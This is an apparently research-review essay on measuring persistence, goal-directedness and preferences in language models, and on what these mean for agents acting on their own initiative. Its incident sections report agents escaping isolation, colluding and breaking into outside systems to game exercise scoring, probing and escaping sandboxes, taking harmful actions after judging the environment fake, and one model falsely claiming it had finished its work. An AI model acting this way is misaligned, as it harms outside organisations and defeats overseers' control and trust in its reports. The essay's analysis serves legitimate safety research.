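To estimate $E[R_{\text{full}}]$, the researchers broke each task into parts. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could repeat its measurements, but each was off by about 10%. The researchers also asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, then used its typical errors to simulate how tall a tower it should have managed. If random choices give 15 cm, the simulation predicts 17 cm, and the model builds 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

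The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, often fell short of what they could do. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. The models ranked similarly across the four main tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something fairly stable. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level predicted from its abilities.

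Two further tests are closer to a free session. In one, a tower of blocks collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. In the other, the researchers counted how many measurements a model took before it submitted an estimate. Both tests ranked the models in mostly the same order as the main tasks did. But weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the measurement, so a high count could reflect a failure to stop rather than the persistence the test was designed to measure. The researchers used medians to limit the influence of these loops.

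The method assumes that the simulation predicts what the model could do on the whole task. In Zhao's calculations, models made more mistakes on the same steps when those steps were part of a longer task, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. Everitt and colleagues found that longer text didn't explain the drop in their tasks, but it could in others.

The measure covers only goals set in the prompt. To adapt it to goals that a model sets itself, an experimenter could take a project from a free session and assign it to the same model in a new session, with an instruction to do it as well as possible. Judges who don't know which result came from which session would score both:

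$$U = \frac{Q_{\text{free}}}{Q_{\text{assigned}}}$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the result, with an empty folder scoring 0. If a model scores 60 for a fractal it chose to make and 80 for one it was assigned, $U$ is 60/80, or 0.75. If ability alone explains why stronger models do more, $U$ should be about the same for weak and strong models. If $U$ rises with capability, stronger models also use a larger share of their ability when free to choose.

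This comparison has weaknesses too. A model could get a high $U$ by choosing a trivial project, so the experimenter would also have to record how ambitious the projects were. Models often change their plans, which makes it unclear which project to assign. A model might not do its best on the assigned version either.

### Putting a price on continuing

Animal-welfare researchers often measure how much an animal wants something by making it work for access. *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?* explains that a simple choice test shows which of two things an animal prefers but not how much it values either. A common method is to put each resource behind a weighted door and add weight until the animal stops pushing. The most weight the animal will push measures how much it wants that resource.

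The method needs something to compare an animal's effort with. The turkey researchers used feed, and the researchers who worked with cows also tested an empty space behind the gate, because an animal that pushes as hard for an empty space as for a brush may simply want to go through the gate. *Broiler Chicks' Motivation for Different Wood Beddings and Amounts of Soiling* also adjusted for ability by measuring the weight pushed as a share of each bird's body weight. Chicks pushed 30% of their body weight for feed and 22–23% for various beddings.

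For a language model, the price could be a set of dull problems that it has to solve before each further turn. The experimenter would raise the number of problems and trace how many turns the model still takes. As *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand* explains in a study of mice, the response to price indicates how much an animal needs something. The usual measure is the elasticity

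$$E = \frac{\Delta \ln Q}{\Delta \ln P}$$

where $Q$ is the amount consumed and $P$ is the price. If doubling the price halves the number of turns, $E$ is −1. A value near zero means that the model continues almost regardless of the price.

Solving a fixed number of problems would be easier for a strong model than for a weak one. As with the chicks, the experimenter could set the required work separately for each model, for instance by choosing problems that it solves 90% of the time. The equivalent of the empty space would be to let models earn turns in which the tools don't work. A model that works as hard for these as for ordinary turns isn't working for the sake of the activity.

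It is also hard to know whether the work a model must do to get an activity is work it would otherwise avoid. Researchers have measured hunger in chickens by how often they peck a key for food, but *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour* notes that hungry birds peck more anyway, so the extra pecking may be a sign of hunger rather than an effort to get food. Similarly, a trained model could solve problems just because it tends to do so. Writing tedious lists may be a better requirement, though only for models that show an aversion to it.

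### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tried a version of this with three Claude models. They asked each model what it would like to talk about and wrote twenty letters on the themes it raised most often. They put these letters in one of four virtual rooms, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could enter rooms, read letters, wait or return to the hallway. It automatically replied to each letter it read.

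Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, moving between rooms was free. In the second, after four letters, the model received 200 coins, and entering a room cost 20 coins for its favourite, 2 for the room of criticism and 10 for the others. In the third, entering a room earned coins instead, 2 for the favourite and 20 for the room of criticism. The table shows the share of letters that each model read in its favourite room, where 25% would mean no preference.

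| Model | Free movement | Paying to enter | Earning coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

In the free condition, the two newer models' behaviour matched what they had said they liked. Tagliabue and Dung argue that the shares under the other conditions also indicate a strong preference, because without one, a room that costs ten times as much should lose nearly all its visits. This evidence is less convincing, because the coins had no other use and rarely ran out. In the sessions where its balance was recorded, Opus always finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins, so it had little reason to economise.

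The price also applied to entering a room, not to reading. Opus read an average of 10.7 letters per session when movement was free and 16.6 when it had to pay, possibly because it stayed longer in rooms it had paid for. In the earning condition, some models went in and out of a room to collect coins without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 worthless coins in ten minutes this way. It may have wanted coins, or it may have treated the reward rule as an instruction to collect them.

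The experiment shows that measures of persistence can be unreliable. In tests of the setup, Sonnet 3.7 usually stopped exploring after five to seven minutes and repeatedly claimed, incorrectly, that it had answered every letter. When the researchers told it that there were 80 letters, it treated this as an instruction to read them all. Opus, the largest model, read fewer letters than Sonnet 4 when movement was free and spent much of its time reflecting in the hallway. Sessions had a time limit, so a slower model also had fewer steps. Tagliabue and Dung warn that models may fail a test for irrelevant reasons, like an animal that physically can't press a lever.

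To test persistence, the experiment would have to apply the price to each further turn and give the model a way to leave. The coins would also need a use, such as buying a tool for later in the session.

### Free choice after the work is done

Psychologists have studied persistence without rewards since the 1970s. Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, calls people intrinsically motivated when they receive "no apparent rewards except the activity itself". Progress Focused's *Classic research Edward Deci (1971)* (2020) describes how students first solved puzzles with blocks, and some then earned money for each puzzle they solved. Deci measured their interest by how long they kept working on the puzzles in a later period when they were free to stop. He concluded that payment had reduced their interest.

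Researchers dispute whether rewards generally have this effect. A 1994 meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce found that the effect was minimal. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that the analysis was seriously flawed and that a newer meta-analysis contradicted it. A criticism of the measure itself matters more here. Ryan, Koestner and Deci (1991), in *Ego-involved persistence*, point out that people may continue in a free-choice period because of internal pressure rather than enjoyment. For example, a student might keep working on a puzzle to prove that it isn't too hard.

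The students in Deci's design had finished what the experimenter asked of them, but a model told to do whatever it likes may still be trying to satisfy a request. An experimenter could instead assign a short puzzle, confirm that the answer is correct and recorded, say that nothing more is needed, and leave the session open. Any turns the model took after that would be better evidence of persistence, though they could still come from a trained tendency to impress users, the model's equivalent of internal pressure.

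Asking the model how interested it was would help only a little. *Motivation in Large Language Models* found that reported motivation correlated strongly with effort, but motivating or discouraging prompts also changed the reports. A prompt could therefore raise both reported motivation and effort even if the model had no lasting preference.

Two versions of the free-choice period can also test whether a model continues only because it fails to stop. In one, the session continues until the model calls a done tool. In the other, it ends after each turn unless the model asks for another. A model that continues only because it fails to stop should have much shorter sessions in the second version, while a model that prefers to continue should ask for more turns. But *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) found that models respond much more strongly than people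 to default options and suggestions. A model may also change its behavior because it reads the default as a hint about what the experimenter wants.

The wording of the exit matters too. Ensign and colleagues let models "switch" conversations because they worried that models might avoid an option to "end" one, although their results on this were mixed. They also note that a model may take the mention of an exit in its instructions as a cue to leave. A third version could ask the model after every turn whether to continue or stop, with the order of the options randomised.

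A further test would hold the length fixed and vary the activity. After the free-choice period begins, the experimenter could offer ten more turns of drawing fractals, ten more turns of sorting files, or the option to stop. Wang and colleagues similarly controlled for length when they compared tedious and creative lists, but stopping wasn't an option. If a model continues when it can draw fractals but stops when the only alternative is sorting files, a general habit of continuing can't explain the difference. The experimenter would first have to check that the model does both activities equally well, because it might otherwise choose the one it is less likely to get wrong.

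### Changing the model

Besides changing a model's situation, as the tests so far do, an experimenter can also change the model itself in a fixed situation, for example by switching its reasoning on and off. Raising the effort setting lengthens runs on assigned tasks, and the same comparison in free time would show whether reasoning also lengthens runs when the model has no task.

Turning reasoning off doesn't fully stop it, however. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that, with reasoning off, a model trained both with and without reasoning still wrote substantially longer outputs than one trained only without it. Further training can make the two modes even more alike. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that much of the improvement from training a model with reasoning off came from reasoning that leaked into its answers. So if free sessions look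 the same with reasoning on and off, the model may have been reasoning in both.

Reasoning may also change preferences. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), three models expressed stronger preferences with reasoning than without it in five of six comparisons. A longer session with reasoning on could therefore reflect fewer errors, more checking or a stronger preference.

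Researchers could learn where persistence comes from by comparing checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Wang and colleagues lacked the base models for this, but researchers can train their own. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) started from the base versions of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to isolate the effect of each stage of post-training. By running free sessions after each stage, researchers would see whether activity rises with general skill or jumps after training on long tasks with tools.

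Base models are hard to test this way because they haven't learned to follow instructions. A base model offered free time may continue the text with a story about somebody's weekend. A better starting point is the first checkpoint that can reliably call tools. Even then, a stage of training often changes ability and inclination together. To separate them, an experimenter could train two copies of a checkpoint on the same tasks, reward extra steps in only one, and compare how versions that score equally well on assigned work use free time.

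### What each explanation predicts

Raising the turn cap is the simplest change to Wang and colleagues' experiment, but the experimenter would have to record what the model does with the extra turns, since it may spend some of them in loops. For each explanation, the table gives the result to expect if that explanation is the main reason stronger models do more.

| Test | Ability | Trained habit | Failure to stop | Preference |
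|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record why sessions end | Weak models break down more often | Strong models seldom choose to stop | Strong models run on after finishing | Strong models stop when only disliked activities remain |
| Require a long session first | Models that pass are about equally active | Strong models still do more | Strong models still run on | Strong models still do more of what they like |
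| Charge for each turn | Little difference once the price fits each model's ability | Activity falls slowly, whatever the activity | Activity hardly falls | Activity falls more slowly for favourite activities |
| Make stopping the default | Little change | Somewhat shorter sessions | Much shorter sessions | Little change |
| Fix the length, vary the activity | No clear choice between equally easy activities | Continues with either activity | Continues with either activity | Continues with one and stops the other |
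| Switch reasoning off | More breakdowns | Shorter sessions if the habit depends on reasoning | More or less repetition | Similar choices of activity |
| Compare checkpoints | Activity rises with skill | Activity jumps after training on long tasks | Repetition changes as stopping improves or worsens | Activity changes when choices between activities change |
| Simplify the tools | Weak models catch up | Strong models still do more | Strong models still run on | Strong models still do more of what they like |
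| Raise the turn cap | Sessions last until the project is finished or breaks down | Long sessions of any activity | Long sessions with much repetition | Long sessions of favourite activities |

A trained habit of working and a failure to stop would often produce similar results, because neither depends much on the activity. The best way to distinguish them is to look at the content of the extra turns. A habit of working should produce new work, while a failure to stop should mostly produce repetition and needless checks. Preference is easier to distinguish from both, because it should make a model stop sooner when only activities it likes less are available. The most useful single experiment would therefore take models that have passed a long ability test, let them choose between stopping and continuing, and vary which activity they can continue with.

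## What would persistence mean for agents that act on their own initiative?

An agent acts on its own initiative when it starts or extends activity that no one asked for. The free-time experiments give little evidence that stronger models, if they do more on an empty computer, might also do more unrequested work on an employer's computer or be harder to stop. The experiments measure only one of three behaviours that people call persistence.

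### Three kinds of persistence

A free-time session can show persistence without a task, rather than persistence towards an assigned goal. The latter means continuing to work despite setbacks, as when an agent tries a tenth way to fix a program after nine have failed. Overstepping means acting beyond what the people in charge have authorised, as when an agent fixes the program by using a colleague's password. An agent can overstep on its first turn, before it has persisted at anything.

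A model can show one of these without the others. Kozachek and Srivastava counted turns of "boundary probing", in which a model tested the limits of its environment, for instance by listing folders above its own. In the nearly empty folder, Apertus-8B averaged 2.15 such turns per run and GPT-4.1-mini averaged none. Yet under the vague work instruction, Apertus usually ended its runs itself and GPT-4.1-mini never did. The model that readily stopped was the one that probed. (These figures come from different prompts and folders, but the models' ranking by how often they ended a run changed little between folders.)

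### Vague instructions at work

Employers will give agents vague instructions far more often than free time. The public-service folders are the closest test of how agents handle vague instructions, and most runs there produced nothing. That leaves more work for the staff who wrote the instruction. If an agent writes nothing, they have to notice, and if it says it needs an instruction, they have to specify the task they had hoped to delegate.

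The other common problem was files that contradicted the records, for example by giving the wrong budget figure. Only about 25 of the 1,800 open-ended runs ended with such a file, and 24 of those runs were Claude Sonnet 4's. When it wrote something that could be checked against the records, it made at least one error about a quarter of the time. The other nine models together made errors in one or two of roughly a hundred such runs.

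A longer file offers more chances for a mistake, so Claude wasn't necessarily more careless. If each figure has a 2% chance of being wrong, a note with five figures has a 10% chance of containing an error, and a report with thirty has a 45% chance. A model that writes fuller reports will therefore produce more reports with errors unless its accuracy improves as fast as its output grows. Claude's next version, Sonnet 4.5, showed no sign of that improvement. Under the same open prompt in the city-budget folder, it contradicted the records in six of fifteen runs, compared with two of fifteen for Sonnet 4, although a difference that small could be chance.

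Boundary probing was rare among the records, at 0.7% of all turns, and most of it was reasoning about program libraries that the harness had blocked, with few attempts to escape. It fell from 0.87 turns per run in the nearly empty folder to 0.34 among the records, and an explicit task reduced it by about as much. Models may therefore probe partly because they have nothing else to work on. But the size of the drop is uncertain, because rewording the prompt cut one model's probing in the nearly empty folder from about three turns per run to almost none.

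This is only mildly reassuring. The team that the agent was supposedly helping had authority over all the unfinished work in the folders, so no agent had to break a rule to do it. Most of the models were also weak by current standards. The study therefore can't show what a strong agent would do if it couldn't do its job without breaking the rules.

The researchers' university used these results to choose an assistant for admissions advice. It picked Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive models in the study, over a more productive model whose work had to be checked, because none of Mistral-Small-2603's files contradicted the records or consisted of filler.

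### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, strong agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the attack. OpenAI had assigned the agents cybersecurity exercises, an estimated 30–40% of which could not be solved by the required method. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to message each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They mainly wanted to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could pass without solving them.

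The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found recklessness, and biased reasoning in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

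All of these agents overstepped while persisting at a task, so the incidents don't show that a model with nothing to do would attack anyone. A harmless free session wouldn't have predicted the incidents, since a model that draws fractals in its free time may still act recklessly when it has an exercise to pass.

Anthropic's follow-up tests show that how often a model oversteps can change while its goal stays the same. Anthropic replayed moments from a run of Claude Opus 4.7 with small changes to what the model saw. Without changes, it took some action against a real company's system in 69% of replays. With further evidence that the company was real, the rate was almost the same, at 67%. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had the same exercise and the same abilities throughout,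 so its overstepping depended largely on what it was told about permission. Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model, was harder to deter and stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

Some of what OpenAI's agents did is harder to classify. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own exercises, and some risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. Nobody had told them to do this, which makes it closer to autonomous initiative than anything in Anthropic's four cases. But it may still have come from training, because OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations. Some gave up a large remaining budget, which suggests that these agents weren't mainly trying to keep themselves running.

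About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the report calls "highly-persistent". The investigation did not cover how training produced the model's behaviour, so we can't tell from the incident whether this persistence came from ability, habit or preference.

### What follows from each explanation

If stronger models do more because they are more able, initiative will grow with each generation unless someone limits it. An agent that leaves a budget alone today because it can't work out how to correct it may rewrite it next year under the same instruction. Employers would then have to set permissions based on what the next model could do, because they couldn't count on it to be as inactive as the current one.

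Overstepping doesn't necessarily grow in the same way. Anthropic gave eight models simulated tasks that they could complete only by testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they ran in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, but the later Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% and Mythos 5.1, the most capable of them, in none. In simulated security exercises, though, both newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, always after stating that they believed the environment was fake.

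If persistence is a trained habit, developers can change it. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 describes one way to do so and a reason developers might choose not to. Anthropic trained two versions, one of which was given some deliberately impossible tasks and rewarded on them only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that these tasks made the model lazy, so it released the other version, which was trained without them and penalised for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave out the impossible tasks. In a later experiment, a version with more training of that kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

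That experiment is fairly good evidence that training can reduce the problem, because both versions started from the same partly trained model. But the commercial incentive favours persistence. Users get annoyed when an agent gives up or asks what they meant, and they don't see the cases where stopping would have prevented harm.

If models continue because they fail to stop, better stopping rules, such as a budget, a turn cap and a working exit, should be enough. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own exercise impossible, recognised this and tried to end the run, but a fault in the harness kept the run going. The model tried to end it seven more times, but it also looked for other ways to finish the exercise and got into an outside organisation's system. A working exit would probably have prevented this. Stopping rules are a weaker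 defence against an agent that has no preference for stopping, because it can overstep well before it reaches a cap.

If the cause is preference, limiting the length of a session doesn't solve the main problem, because a model's preferences may also affect its assigned work. Wang and colleagues warn that models could steer interactions towards tasks they prefer, or work less hard on others. Experiments have found only small and inconsistent effects on the quality of assigned work, but those experiments specified the task. A vague instruction leaves more room for preference to affect what gets done. An agent told to see what needs doing could repair an interesting script and leave dull forms unchecked, and its log would still look like a busy and successful run. A supervisor would have to look for what the agent had left out to notice the problem.

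Inconsistent preferences would create a different risk. Suppose an agent that can spend money prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it has B, someone could charge it a small fee to trade B for A, another to trade A for C and a third to trade C for B. The agent would then have B again and less money. Stronger models had fewer such cycles when choosing between questions, so this weakness may shrink as models improve, even if their preferences influence their actions more.

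These explanations can all be partly true, and each needs its own remedy. A turn cap won't correct a bias towards interesting work, and training a model to accept failure won't help if the harness keeps running when the model tries to stop.

### Should developers encourage free exploration?

Some researchers want agents to direct more of their own activity. *Is this machine playing?* proposes a period of play before an agent starts work, much like human childhood. Instead of writing a list of tasks, developers would build a rich simulated world and let the agent find out what it can do there. They could also train models to be more playful.

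The main argument for this is that free exploration can produce knowledge nobody thought to ask for. The island agents learned reusable skills, and some ran sensible experiments. One unexpectedly reached a ledge that had seemed too high, so it removed a supporting block and tried again to find out how high it could climb. But the agents sometimes accepted explanations too quickly. One concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation did not model aerodynamics.

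The researchers suggest that agents could correct such errors by sharing what they learn. That may work, but sharing speeds up all learning, including learning that developers are trying to prevent. OpenAI's agents used their shared messages mostly to spread ways of cheating.

*Is this machine playing?* concedes that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and could weaken human oversight. It proposes letting agents play only in suitable places, with containment and extra monitoring. A car on the road or a robot in a factory should not improvise. The island meets this standard because each agent was cut off from the internet and the software recorded everything the agent did.

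However, OpenAI and Anthropic also believed that their agents were contained. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in simulations tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure, and Mythos 5 repeatedly gave being in a simulation as a reason to continue. An agent that learns to do as it likes in a simulated world could likewise mistake the real world for a simulation, though nothing on the island shows this happening.

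Letting agents explore a well-isolated world is reasonable because the risk is low and the results are informative. There is much less reason to make deployed models more playful. No one has shown that free exploration teaches an agent more than the same number of hours of assigned practice, and a stronger tendency to start unrequested activity would cause problems in most jobs.

### AI welfare

Some philosophers argue that AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and that their preferences may be evidence of those interests. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason to study preferences but take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status.

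How the findings bear on a model's welfare depends on the theory of welfare. If a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it wants, stable choices between tasks are relevant evidence, though it remains to be decided whether a disposition to choose something amounts to wanting it. If welfare requires feelings such as pleasure or suffering, the choices alone can't establish that a model has any welfare. *Is this machine playing?* likewise treats play as a pattern of behaviour and leaves open whether the agents enjoy it.

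Turn counts are poor evidence on either theory, since loops and failed commands also affect them. Choices between activities are more useful. A developer who wanted to take models' possible interests into account as a precaution could use them as a guide to what to offer, such as fewer tedious lists or more open-ended writing. They would not show how much any of it mattered to the model. Wang and colleagues measured effort in tokens because they had no better measure, and they acknowledge that token counts may not capture exertion, if models experience it.
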